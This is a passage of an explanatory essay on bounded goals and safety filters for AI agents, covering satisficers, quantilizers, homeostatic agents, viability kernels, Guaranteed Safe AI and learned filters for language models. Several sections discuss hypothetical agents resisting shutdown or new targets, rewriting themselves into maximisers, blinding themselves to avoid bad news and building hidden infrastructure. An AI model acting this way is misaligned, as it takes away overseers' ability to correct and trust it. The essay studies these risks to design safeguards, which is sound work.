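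The aspiration rule has a different gap, since a regulator can also reach an expected catch of 90 tonnes by catching 60 tonnes 91 per cent of the time and 400 tonnes the other 9 per cent. The SatisfIA researchers give a more alarming example, in which an agent has to restore the world's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet that target in expectation by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The researchers therefore want the agent to favour safer policies among those that meet the target, for example by avoiding large variations or large changes to the environment. The table assumes that the agent mixes the two plans closest to the target.

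The homeostatic agent is a maximiser too, but its score has a peak instead of rising forever. Squaring the deviations also discourages it from neglecting one variable. A single variable that is off by 10 units adds 100 to the penalty, while ten variables that are each off by 1 add only 10 altogether. As Pihlakas notes, eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

### How a satisficer can become a maximiser

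Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argued that satisficing is unstable in an agent that can rewrite itself. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, he compares the expected score when an agent maximises *U* with the expected score when it satisfices *U*:

E[*U*, given an agent that maximises *U*] ≥ E[*U*, given an agent that satisfices *U*].

If a complicated strategy would meet a satisficer's threshold, so would becoming a maximiser that then looks for a strategy. A self-improving agent may also find it easier to rewrite itself than to work out the strategy. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless designers very carefully rule out this route.

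The inequality proves that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. If remaining a satisficer also meets the threshold, the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties, which the term "satisficer" does not specify.

In some cases, however, a satisficer's only acceptable option is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a game show that pays in paperclips. A contestant who loses a coin toss gets 8 paperclips. One who wins is offered 9, and can refuse them to get 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would accept the 9, so its expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, so its expected prize is 9. The satisficer therefore meets its threshold only if it becomes a maximiser before the toss.

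This happens because the satisficer judges each move separately. If it could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it, it would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite itself. It would then act like a maximiser in this game, but in games where several strategies meet the threshold, it could still choose any of them.

A satisficer could also build a maximiser and leave it running. Suppose the regulator could hand the fishery over to software that maximises the catch. This sixth plan meets the 90-tonne threshold, so the satisficer picks it a quarter of the time. If past regulators would have done this once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. MIRI gives this as an advantage of quantilizing, but it depends on delegation being rare in the base distribution. The more often people hand decisions to optimising software, the less protection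 their past behaviour provides. The SatisfIA researchers forbid their agent to maximise any function of the state of the world, but have left aside how to stop it from causing others to do so.

### Making sure of staying inside

An instruction to keep the world inside a set can also become a maximisation problem without being reworded. If a history has a value of 1 when the world stays in the set and 0 when it doesn't, the expected value is the probability of staying inside. An agent that maximises this value always prefers a higher probability.

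Suppose poachers have an 8 per cent chance of pushing the fish stock below its floor, and each patrol boat halves the risk. Three boats reduce it to 1 per cent. An agent that only has to keep the risk at or below 1 per cent can stop there, but one that minimises the risk would still add a tenth boat to reduce it from about 0.016 to 0.008 per cent. If safety always takes priority over cost, it would do this whatever the boat cost. A strict enough fixed limit can also be expensive. Reducing the risk to below one in a million would take 17 boats.

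The worst-case form of the viability kernel doesn't create this incentive. If no disturbance within the stated limits can take a car out of its safe set, the car is safe, and more resources can't make it safer. The incentive returns when disturbances have no firm limit and the designer asks for the highest possible probability of staying in the set instead of a chance constraint.

Gathering resources doesn't always raise the probability, either. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. This is a reason to expect restraint only from an agent too weak to overcome that opposition.

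A requirement about the agent's own estimates can also fail if the agent avoids new information. In the same discussion, a commenter considered an agent that must never let its expected score fall below the threshold. Once that score is above the threshold, the agent can blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall without new information. An agent told to keep its estimate of the fish stock above 150 tonnes could likewise stop counting fish.

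### Power-seeking beyond maximisers

Turner and Tadepalli argue more generally that avoiding maximisation doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. Power here means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes, and a dead or deactivated agent has very little of it. Their result concerns *retargetable* decision rules, meaning rules where changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from one group of outcomes to another.

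The video game Pac-Man illustrates this. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 points to these three outcomes. A maximiser dies under the two assignments that make death worth 10 and survives under the other four. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives under the two assignments that make death worth 0 and survives half the time under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

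Averaged over the six assignments, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that chose among the three outcomes at random. They tend to survive because two of the three outcomes require it, and weaker optimisation doesn't remove this tendency.

The general result compares a small group of options, *A*, with a larger group, *B*, that contains *n* copies of *A*. A copy is the group you get from *A* by swapping some outcomes. For any assignment of values to outcomes, at least *n* times as many of its rearrangements make the agent favour *B* as make it favour *A*. The proof for satisficers requires a finite set of options that, as a whole, is unchanged by swapping the outcomes. It also requires the agent to pick uniformly among acceptable options. The proof for quantilizers requires a uniform base distribution.

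The theorem does not cover a quantilizer that imitates past regulators, because the quantilizer's base distribution distinguishes between options for reasons other than their scores. This is how it protects against strange plans. Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for any rule that depends only on the expected scores of the available options. That version does not cover an aspiration-based agent with additional safety criteria, which also uses other information.

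The rearranged goals must also be among those the designer would consider. A homeostatic agent maximises a score with a single peak at a sensible target, but swapping the values of two outcomes at random rarely produces another such score. If the designer considers only such scores, reaching the theorem's conclusion requires a separate argument that enough of them favour the larger group.

The agent must also be capable enough to reach the larger group. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. An early deep-learning agent called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not redirect it to another. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. They also say their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

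Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can infer little from such theorems about what a given agent will do. He examines an earlier paper on optimal policies by Turner and other colleagues, and expects many of his criticisms to apply to its successors. An agent acts on its actual values. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will choose shutdown, however many rearrangements of those values would lead it elsewhere.

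Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. Offering agents Dreamland would then make them harmless, easily solving a threat that is supposed to be lasting. This may sound implausible because a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. If so, counting states was also a poor reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

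He also distinguishes between finding power useful and pursuing it no matter what else is lost. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The objection is weaker against an agent whose only goal is to stay in a set with high probability, because it cares about nothing else.

In a post also titled *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner calls the usual worries about utility maximisation "subtly misguided". He also thinks that the earlier paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain, and that the later one does so to a lesser degree. The theorems show that a designer can't assume a non-maximising rule is safe, but predicting what an agent will do requires looking at its actual goal.

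### Conduct, the world and the agent's survival

A set-based goal can restrict the agent's conduct, the state of the world, or the state of the agent. In the fishery, a rule about conduct might be "never approve a catch above 100 tonnes". A rule about the world might be "the stock must never fall below 150 tonnes". A rule about the agent might be "the monitoring system must keep running".

An agent that is switched off approves no catches, so shutdown guarantees that it obeys the rule about conduct. Even an agent that maximises its probability of obeying therefore has no reason to resist shutdown. But the stock can collapse even while the agent obeys the rule. A narrow rule about conduct also wouldn't stop the agent from building another system that approves larger catches.

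Under the rule about the world, shutdown matters if the agent's work helps to protect the stock. Suppose the stock has a 99 per cent chance of staying above its floor while the agent runs, and a 95 per cent chance if someone switches it off. An agent that maximises this chance gains four percentage points by preventing shutdown. An agent that only needs a 90 per cent chance can accept either outcome. Under the rule about the agent itself, shutdown is a failure by definition. Homeostasis in animals mainly regulates the animal's own state, so a designer who borrows the idea has to choose different variables.

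A rule about the world can lead an agent to resist shutdown even when the agent maximises nothing. Suppose a controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a wall 40 metres away, and can either allow or block an attempt to cut the controller's power. If nothing else can apply the brakes, allowing the power cut takes the car out of the viability kernel, so a filter that correctly protects the kernel would prevent the controller from allowing it.

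The designer can avoid this by treating shutdown as a disturbance that the controller cannot prevent. The safe set then contains only states in which losing the controller is harmless. For a car with no other equipment, these are the states in which it is stationary. If the car has an independent brake that engages fully and immediately when the power fails, the safe set is the whole original kernel, and the controller no longer has to stay on to keep the car safe.

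### Replies from designers of non-maximising agents

Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent has little reason to seize resources, because it can rest once every variable is close to its target. He also expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt than a maximiser. It should assume that people may change its targets, so it has little to gain from planning far ahead.

The shape of the score makes the agent rest once its targets are met, at least until something disturbs the variables, but it doesn't make the agent accept new targets. If the agent expects a new target to move the fish stock away from the current target, its current score gives it a reason to resist the change. The designer has to build in willingness to accept new targets separately, and Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need working out and testing.

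Pihlakas also concedes that an agent with too strong a safety constraint might use all the universe's resources to check that it was safe. He proposes giving safety checks diminishing returns, so that other goals eventually matter more. In the patrol example, the agent would stop buying boats when the next reduction in risk was worth less than the boat. This works only if the score also counts the cost of a boat, and it lets the agent trade safety against other goals. Unattainable targets cause a similar problem, because the agent can end up giving all its attention to the variable that is always furthest from its target. He says that designers may have to abandon such targets.

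The SatisfIA researchers want to hard-code the decision rule instead of letting it emerge from training. Their method calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can reach from each state. At each step, it mixes an action that would fall short of the target with one that would overshoot it. It then moves the target to the same relative position within the range still attainable. The researchers prove that if the agent's model is correct and the original target is attainable, the expected total equals that target.

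An exact target removes the incentive to collect more than necessary, but it is a bad way to specify safety. If the target is a 99 per cent chance of avoiding failure and a completely safe plan is available, the agent has to mix in a dangerous plan to bring the chance down to 99 per cent. The researchers also allow interval targets, and a target of 99 to 100 per cent would avoid this problem.

### Homeostasis in language models

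*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep variables near their targets in text-only simulations. At each of 100 steps, the model received the full history and its latest rewards, then chose how much to add to each variable. The variables also changed at random by a few units. The reward fell when a variable was too high or too low. Each model attempted each task ten times.

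With one variable, both models mostly succeeded, and waited when the variable was too high. With two independent variables, both often started well but later pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at nearly every step. By step 96, that variable was 232 units above its target. In another run, the model added larger and larger amounts, reaching 325 at step 99, when the variable was almost 11,000 above its target.

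The models were losing reward by doing this, so although it looks like maximisation, they were not exploiting an error in the score. They also were not gathering resources to be surer of staying within a range. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions, or fallen back on a habit of treating more as better, but they did not test the underlying mechanism. They looked for failures by reading the logs and report no overall failure rates. Both models are far weaker than those available in 2026.

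The experiment shows that stating a bounded goal in a prompt doesn't ensure bounded behaviour. In a related task, the models had to divide their effort between two goals with diminishing returns, and both models tended to put all of it into one goal. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped, but some runs still failed. In the two-variable task, a simple filter that blocked additions to any variable already above its target would have prevented both runaway increases, whatever caused them.

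## What each framing must know about the safe set

A filter that blocks additions to a variable already above its target needs only the target and an accurate reading of the variable. A filter that keeps a car from hitting a wall needs a definition of failure (touching the wall), the car's speed and distance from the wall, how hard the brakes can slow the car, and a limit on how much ice can weaken them. The car must also start in a state from which it can still stop.

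Small errors in this knowledge can cause a crash. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and brakes fully at the last moment its filter allows. If the designer didn't know about a post 2 metres in front of the wall, the car hits the post at about 4.5 m/s. If the speedometer reads 5 per cent low, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 36 metres instead of 40, and the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

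The methods need this knowledge in different forms:

| | What counts as failure | How the world responds to actions | Disturbances | Present state | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability theory | a set of states | every direction in which the system can move | every disturbance the designer allows for | all state variables | in the viability kernel |
| Reachability analysis | a margin that is negative in failure | equations, a simulator or recorded data | a range, from which it assumes the worst | all state variables | *V* at least 0 |
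| Barrier function | enough to show that no failure has *h* ≥ 0 | how each action changes *h* | a limit on how fast they can lower *h* | the variables in *h* and its rate of change | *h* at least 0 |
| Shield | a rule in logic | a finite model of whatever affects safety | every move open to the environment, or its probability | the matching state of the finite model | in the winning region |
| Score | a penalty, weighed against everything else of value | nothing in advance, if the agent learns by trial | nothing in advance, if the agent meets them in training | enough to choose well and to measure the reward | no requirement |
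| *If this is wrong* | the system enters a failure nobody listed, or avoids harmless states | the fallback policy fails, or the filter blocks safe actions | a larger disturbance causes failure, or an exaggerated one shrinks the safe set | the filter judges actions for the wrong state | failure may already be unavoidable |

Classical reachability analysis is among the more demanding methods. Tabbara and colleagues note that it assumes few state variables, known dynamics and a failure set specified by hand. Maximising a score seems to require the least prior knowledge, but only because the agent can crash and learn from it.

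### When the set is too large or too small

Suppose the fish in the earlier example stop breeding reliably below 250 tonnes, but the regulator believes that any stock above 150 tonnes is acceptable. With a minimum catch of 60 tonnes, the regulator calculates that a stock of 200 tonnes is viable, although it may be about to collapse. The regulator's safe set is too large, so a filter that enforces it perfectly will still allow the collapse.

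If the regulator sets the floor too high, the boats lose some of their catch. With a floor of 700 tonnes, the largest catch the stock can sustain is 84 tonnes a year instead of 100. With a floor of 820, the kernel is empty, because landing even the minimum of 60 tonnes a year eventually brings the stock down to 816.

An unsure designer can therefore choose a smaller safe set and lose only performance, as long as the kernel doesn't become empty. A score has no equally safe direction in which to err. Giving the fish stock more weight protects the fish but may put the boats out of business, and anything the designer leaves out has a weight of zero. A safe set doesn't protect omissions either, but they can be easier to add. To add seabirds that eat the same fish to the safe set, the regulator needs to know the smallest stock the birds can live on. Adding them to a score also requires deciding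 how many tonnes of catch they are worth.

### Learning the boundary from safe drivers

An experienced off-road driver avoids ground that would flip the vehicle, but may be unable to state exactly what makes ground unsafe. *Inverse constraint learning* is used to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe ground from recordings of safe driving. It also requires the reward the driver was pursuing, because it searches for constraints that explain why the driver passed up more rewarding routes.

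Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this method recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than only the failure set. A driver who never crashes never enters such a state, so the recordings contain no car doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall, and none that has hit it. The policies that never hit the wall are exactly those that never enter the tube, so safe driving alone can't reveal which of the two the driver had in mind.

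The algorithm first trains a policy to maximise the reward with no constraint. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states that this policy visits from those the driver visits. The best possible classifier gives each state the value

*c*(*s*) = log( ρ_policy(*s*) / ρ_driver(*s*) ),

where ρ is how often each of them visits *s*. The driver never visits the tube, so *c* is infinite there, and the algorithm forbids those states. The proof assumes that *c* is finite everywhere else, which requires a driver who visits every safe state at least occasionally. Real drivers don't. If they always brake early, the recordings also lack many safe states, and the algorithm can forbid those too.

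Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations each from an agile version of the car and a clumsier one, and calculated the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. Each car's learned constraint resembled its true tube. For the agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, believed they were recovering the failure set.

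The distinction matters when an engineer moves a learned constraint to another machine. Suppose the algorithm learns from drivers whose brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² that a car at 20 m/s must stay 80 metres from the wall. A car with normal brakes needs only 40 metres, so if it obeys this rule it stays off 40 metres of safe road. The reverse can be dangerous. If the algorithm learns from drivers with normal brakes that 40 metres is enough, a car with the weak brakes that starts braking there will hit the wall at 14 m/s. The weak-braked car's engineer has to treat the learned tube as a failure set and calculate a new tube around it. Qadri and colleagues show that this second calculation can also forbid more than necessary, though it happens to give the right answer for a car braking in a straight line.

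They suggest, as future work, learning constraints from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. As machines with better brakes were added to the examples, the forbidden set would shrink towards the wall.

Engineers can also train the filter to account for the robot's body. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, point out that when two robots move their hands along the same path, the rest of their arms may move differently, so the same action can be safe for one and cause a collision for the other. They trained a single safety value function on four simulated two-armed robots, with each robot's structure as part of the input. The filter also reduced collisions on a fifth robot that it had not been trained on.

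### Exploring outwards from a safe seed

A machine can also learn the boundary from its own experience through safe exploration. It must start from a *seed*, a small set of states that the designer already knows to be safe. It then extends the seed using an assumption about how quickly danger can grow.

Suppose engineers know that a car stops within 10 metres from a speed of 10 m/s, and assume that each additional metre per second adds at most 5 metres to the stopping distance. They can then safely test the brakes at 11 m/s with 15 metres of clear road. The car stops in 12.1 metres, so 17.1 metres is enough for a test at 12 m/s. If they continue in steps of 1 m/s, they need 41.1 metres of road for the test at 20 m/s, and the car uses 40. Without the intermediate tests, they would have needed 60 metres under the same assumption.

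If the assumption is false, a test can end in a crash. For example, the tyres might start to slide at 16 m/s and suddenly add 10 metres to the stopping distance. This kind of exploration also can't cross a dangerous region to find a safe one on the other side. It works best when tests are quick and the machine can return to the seed after each one. A fishery provides perhaps one measurement a year, and a stock may take many years to recover from too large a catch.

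### Filters that work from images

The car's designer knew which variables mattered, but a robot arm with a camera starts with only images. Engineers can train a *world model*, which compresses each image into a list of numbers called a *latent state* and predicts how the robot's actions will change that state. Nakamura and colleagues used one in their experiment with an open bag of sweets. They specified failure by labelling images as safe or unsafe, which is much easier than writing a formula for a spill.

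Newer filters let users change the failure set without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) measures how similar the current latent state is to a failure the user specifies, and a calibrated threshold sets how similar it must be to count as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language, such as avoiding certain objects. The filter reduced violations, but transferred only partly to constraints that were not in its training data.

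A latent state can contain only what the sensors record and the network keeps. Suppose a car's latent state includes its distance from the wall but not its speed. At 30 metres, a car moving at 10 m/s can stop in time and one moving at 20 m/s cannot, but the filter cannot distinguish them. If the top speed is 20 m/s, the filter can prevent every crash only by braking every car at 40 metres, including one moving at 5 m/s that could stop in 2.5 metres.

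Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure this loss of safe actions. They sort recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of the safe actions to reject every unsafe action in the data.

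In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels. A separate network trained only on those labels had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions. Such a network can recover details that the world model discarded, but not those that the sensors didn't record.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used a real robot arm to study the effect of missing information. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax rose above 72°C. A filter using both an infrared camera and an ordinary one lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift it in 85 per cent of trials.

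Accuracy alone would have understated how much information about safety was missing from ordinary images. A classifier using these images correctly labelled 87 per cent of cases as safe or unsafe, but Kim and colleagues estimated that the images removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80 per cent for infrared images.

They then trained a model that received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but usually earlier than the filter with the infrared camera, and at less consistent temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, although it still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature precisely.

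In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Images showed a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. With only images, the model predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

Kim and colleagues compensated by making the filter stricter. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that would let through about 12 per cent of the movements that cause spills. The image-only filter had to reject any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 per cent or more, while a filter that also used a touch sensor could allow up to 24 per cent. In new trials with full bottles, the robot spilled rice 14 per cent of the time with either filter. With empty bottles, the touch filter allowed the harmless pouring movement in 60 per cent of trials, compared with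 18 per cent for the image-only filter.

This method, called conformal calibration, needs recorded failures. According to the theorem that Mootz and colleagues use, limiting the chance of accepting an unsafe action to δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions. A limit of 1 per cent requires 99, and a limit of one in a million requires 999,999. Engineers can record 99 failures if each is a rice spill, but not if each is a power grid collapse. The theorem also assumes that future unsafe actions resemble the recorded ones, which may stop being true once an agent searches for actions that the filter misjudges.

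### Unfamiliar situations

World models can also make confident mistakes about situations missing from their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid a region it never entered during training. When the world model predicted the result of driving in, its images showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would allow the car to drive in.

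Seo and colleagues dealt with this by adding unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They trained several networks to predict the next latent state and treated strong disagreement between the predictions as a failure. They then calculated the safe set in the usual way, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot would inevitably reach an unfamiliar situation.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one:

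| | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% | never |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The extra caution helped, but one attempt in five still failed. The networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and an unfamiliar situation can be harmless. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, so their filter, like safe exploration, needs a known starting point. They suggest that safe exploration could later extend the world model's knowledge.

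### Needs, values and conversations

Spilt rice is easy to recognise as a failure, but it is harder to say what counts as failure for an AI system that advises millions of people. Bajcsy and Fisac propose separating needs from values, so that the failure set has to cover only violations of critical needs, which can do unacceptable and often irreparable damage.

They give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends heating it in a bowl, the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter would change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

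The need in this example, to avoid injury, is easy to state, but the rest of the knowledge is much harder to obtain than it was for the car. The dynamics include how the child will respond, and the state includes what the child believes, which the chatbot can't observe. Bajcsy and Fisac want the filter to maintain safety for any conceivable human behaviour. Taken literally, this could leave the viability kernel empty, because a child who might do anything could microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot recommended. The designer therefore has to limit the behaviour the filter guards against. Bajcsy and Fisac hope AI models trained on human behaviour can help set these limits, but they consider how pessimistic the filter should be an open problem.

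The line between needs and values can also be hard to draw. Bajcsy and Fisac count irreparable financial loss from poor investment advice as a catastrophic outcome. A small loss is merely unwelcome, so a designer has to decide how large a loss violates a need. That amount will differ between a millionaire and someone who needs the money for rent.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a family of proposals for applying similar methods to very capable AI systems. Its *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, its *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and its *verifier* checks that those outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The specification corresponds to the failure set, the world model to the dynamics and disturbances, and the verifier to the monitor of a safety filter. The paper *In response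 to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach as a way to contain a powerful system and still get useful work from it without having to change its goals.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that a verifier would also need detailed data about the world's present state. He notes that the guarantees for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software but not the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises similar doubts about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he likens what some of the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

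The defence is that a world model can be inexact as long as it is *sound*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The worst-case model of the icy road worked in the same way.

But a sound model is easy to build if it doesn't also have to be useful. A model in which the brakes might fail at any moment is sound, but only a stationary car is safe under it. It is harder to find limits that are true and still leave the system something to do. In the defence's biological example, scientists could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The method requires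 much less knowledge than simulating a whole body, but it still needs reliable predictions about each pair of proteins.

Another protection recommended in the defence is to monitor the system and switch to a more conservative controller when events depart from the model. This works only if the discrepancy appears early enough. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if its brakes deliver only 4 m/s², so it can stop in time if the weak braking is detected 60 metres from a wall, but not at 40 metres.

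Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. According to the defence, short periods can be enough if a trusted backup controller is available, because the verifier then only has to show what the monitor of a safety filter shows, that the backup could still take over after the next step or two.

Other critics consider the specification the harder problem. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom the defence quotes, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of what the model doesn't cover. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asked how anyone could specify that a program must not trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, which a series of ordinary requests might do. The commenter argued that it is feasible to prove a program behaves as intended, but that proving it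 harms nothing else would require knowing everything it could harm.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental. He reports that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Under Dickson's post, an advocate of verification replied to a similar objection that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software. This is a good answer to worst-case results about computation, but it doesn't help with the database server, which somebody else designed.

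The advocate's narrower aim was to protect infrastructure with software and hardware that provably resist attack. Another commenter objected that an AI system could build its own hidden infrastructure, and the advocate agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. A specification can be correct for the protected systems and still not cover hidden infrastructure where harm begins.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that many of the greatest difficulties would come earlier, in modelling and specification. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about substantial pieces of real software, so proving is much less of an obstacle than it was. According to the defence, AI will also help with modelling, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising consequences of a specification. But people should be able to check the finished model, since an AI system that wrote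 it unsupervised could introduce errors, accidentally or deliberately.

The defence of Guaranteed Safe AI recommends it for power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do. It also describes the approach as unpromising for chatbots, because a formal definition of safety for natural language seems out of reach. The filters that Bajcsy and Fisac propose for conversations would instead have to learn from examples to recognise many violations of human needs, and their guarantees would depend on how well they had learned.

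## Experiments with language models and AI agents

Several research groups have built learned filters for language models, mostly small ones. Others have tested how agents pursue a goal when they are given a rule but nothing enforces it. These results should be considered separately because the two arrangements fail for different reasons. A filter is a separate program that enforces a safe set by replacing unsafe actions, so it fails when it doesn't recognise a danger. Without a filter, the agent can still take every forbidden action, so a rule can also fail because the agent understands it and breaks it.

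### A safety filter that reads text

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a language model with one billion parameters, as an alternative to refusal. It takes a description of the situation as input and estimates *Q*, the smallest margin to expect after a given action. The same network supplies the fallback policy.

In the main test, an agent drove a simulated vehicle past obstacles and could only steer. At each step it read the vehicle's position and heading, the direction and distance of the obstacles, and the distances to the edges of the road. It then chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge, which the simulator measured. ReGuard's training also aimed at reaching a goal, so Pandya and colleagues could let it drive by itself and compare it with other policies:

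| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, labels from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a filter that received exact coordinates instead of text. The two policies with one-step training learned from a verdict on each action, not from later outcomes. One did slightly better than ReGuard and the other did far worse, and the main difference between them was the source of the verdicts. The better policy's verdicts came from a filter that already had the safe set, and this simple reward was enough. In this test, good information about the safe set mattered more than the form in which the policy received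 it.

ReGuard tended to overestimate its fallback policy's ability to keep the vehicle safe. It approved 99 per cent of actions after which the policy could do so, but rejected only 56 per cent of those after which the policy would fail. Because of these errors, the usual guarantee for safety filters doesn't apply to ReGuard. Discounting, which enlarges the safe set, may contribute to the problem. When Pandya and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge actions, it erred the other way, rejecting 94 per cent of those from which the best policy could still have recovered.

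### A warning that comes too late

Pandya and colleagues then let three open language models of different sizes drive, with ReGuard intervening only when it predicted a failure. Without retraining, the same filter gave each model a higher success rate than the other filters did.

One of the other filters was a version of LlamaGuard, a classifier that normally detects unsafe text. Pandya and colleagues retrained it to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, and it could respond only by stopping the simulation. This gave it the lowest failure rate of all, but the drivers reached the goal no more often than they did without a filter. The low failure rate would not carry over to a real road, because a car keeps moving when the driver refuses to steer.

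Adding a fallback policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, even when that policy had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs by itself. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise actions that lead straight into the failure set, and by the time it flagged one, the vehicle was often already outside the viability kernel. ReGuard's monitor and fallback policy were trained together, so the monitor tended to intervene while the fallback policy could still avoid failure.

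The other tests are weaker evidence. In a simulated shop, an agent had to bring a basket under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, while the model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any safety training for the task. With only eight cases, a difference of two baskets could easily be luck.

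In the last test, ReGuard gave advice instead of steering, and another language model played the human driver. The advice reduced failures from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent. The test resembles the conversational filters that Bajcsy and Fisac propose, because the person's response is part of the dynamics. However, ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt and only had to phrase it persuasively.

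Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, which many tasks lack. The driving models were also not trained against ReGuard, so the tests measure how well it corrects ordinary bad driving, not how well it withstands an agent that looks for its mistakes.

### Steering a sentence away from offence

The same mathematics can apply to text generation if each new token is treated as a step and the language model's internal activations as the state. The boundary of the safe set is harder to define. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, used a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability *c* of being offensive, the margin to the boundary is 0.5 − *c*.

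BRT-Align predicts the smallest margin a reply will reach if the language model continues without intervention. When the prediction is too low, it tries small random changes to the model's internal state and keeps the change with the highest prediction. "BRT" stands for backward reachable tube, but the set of states with negative predictions is larger than the tube, because steering can still prevent failure from many of these states.

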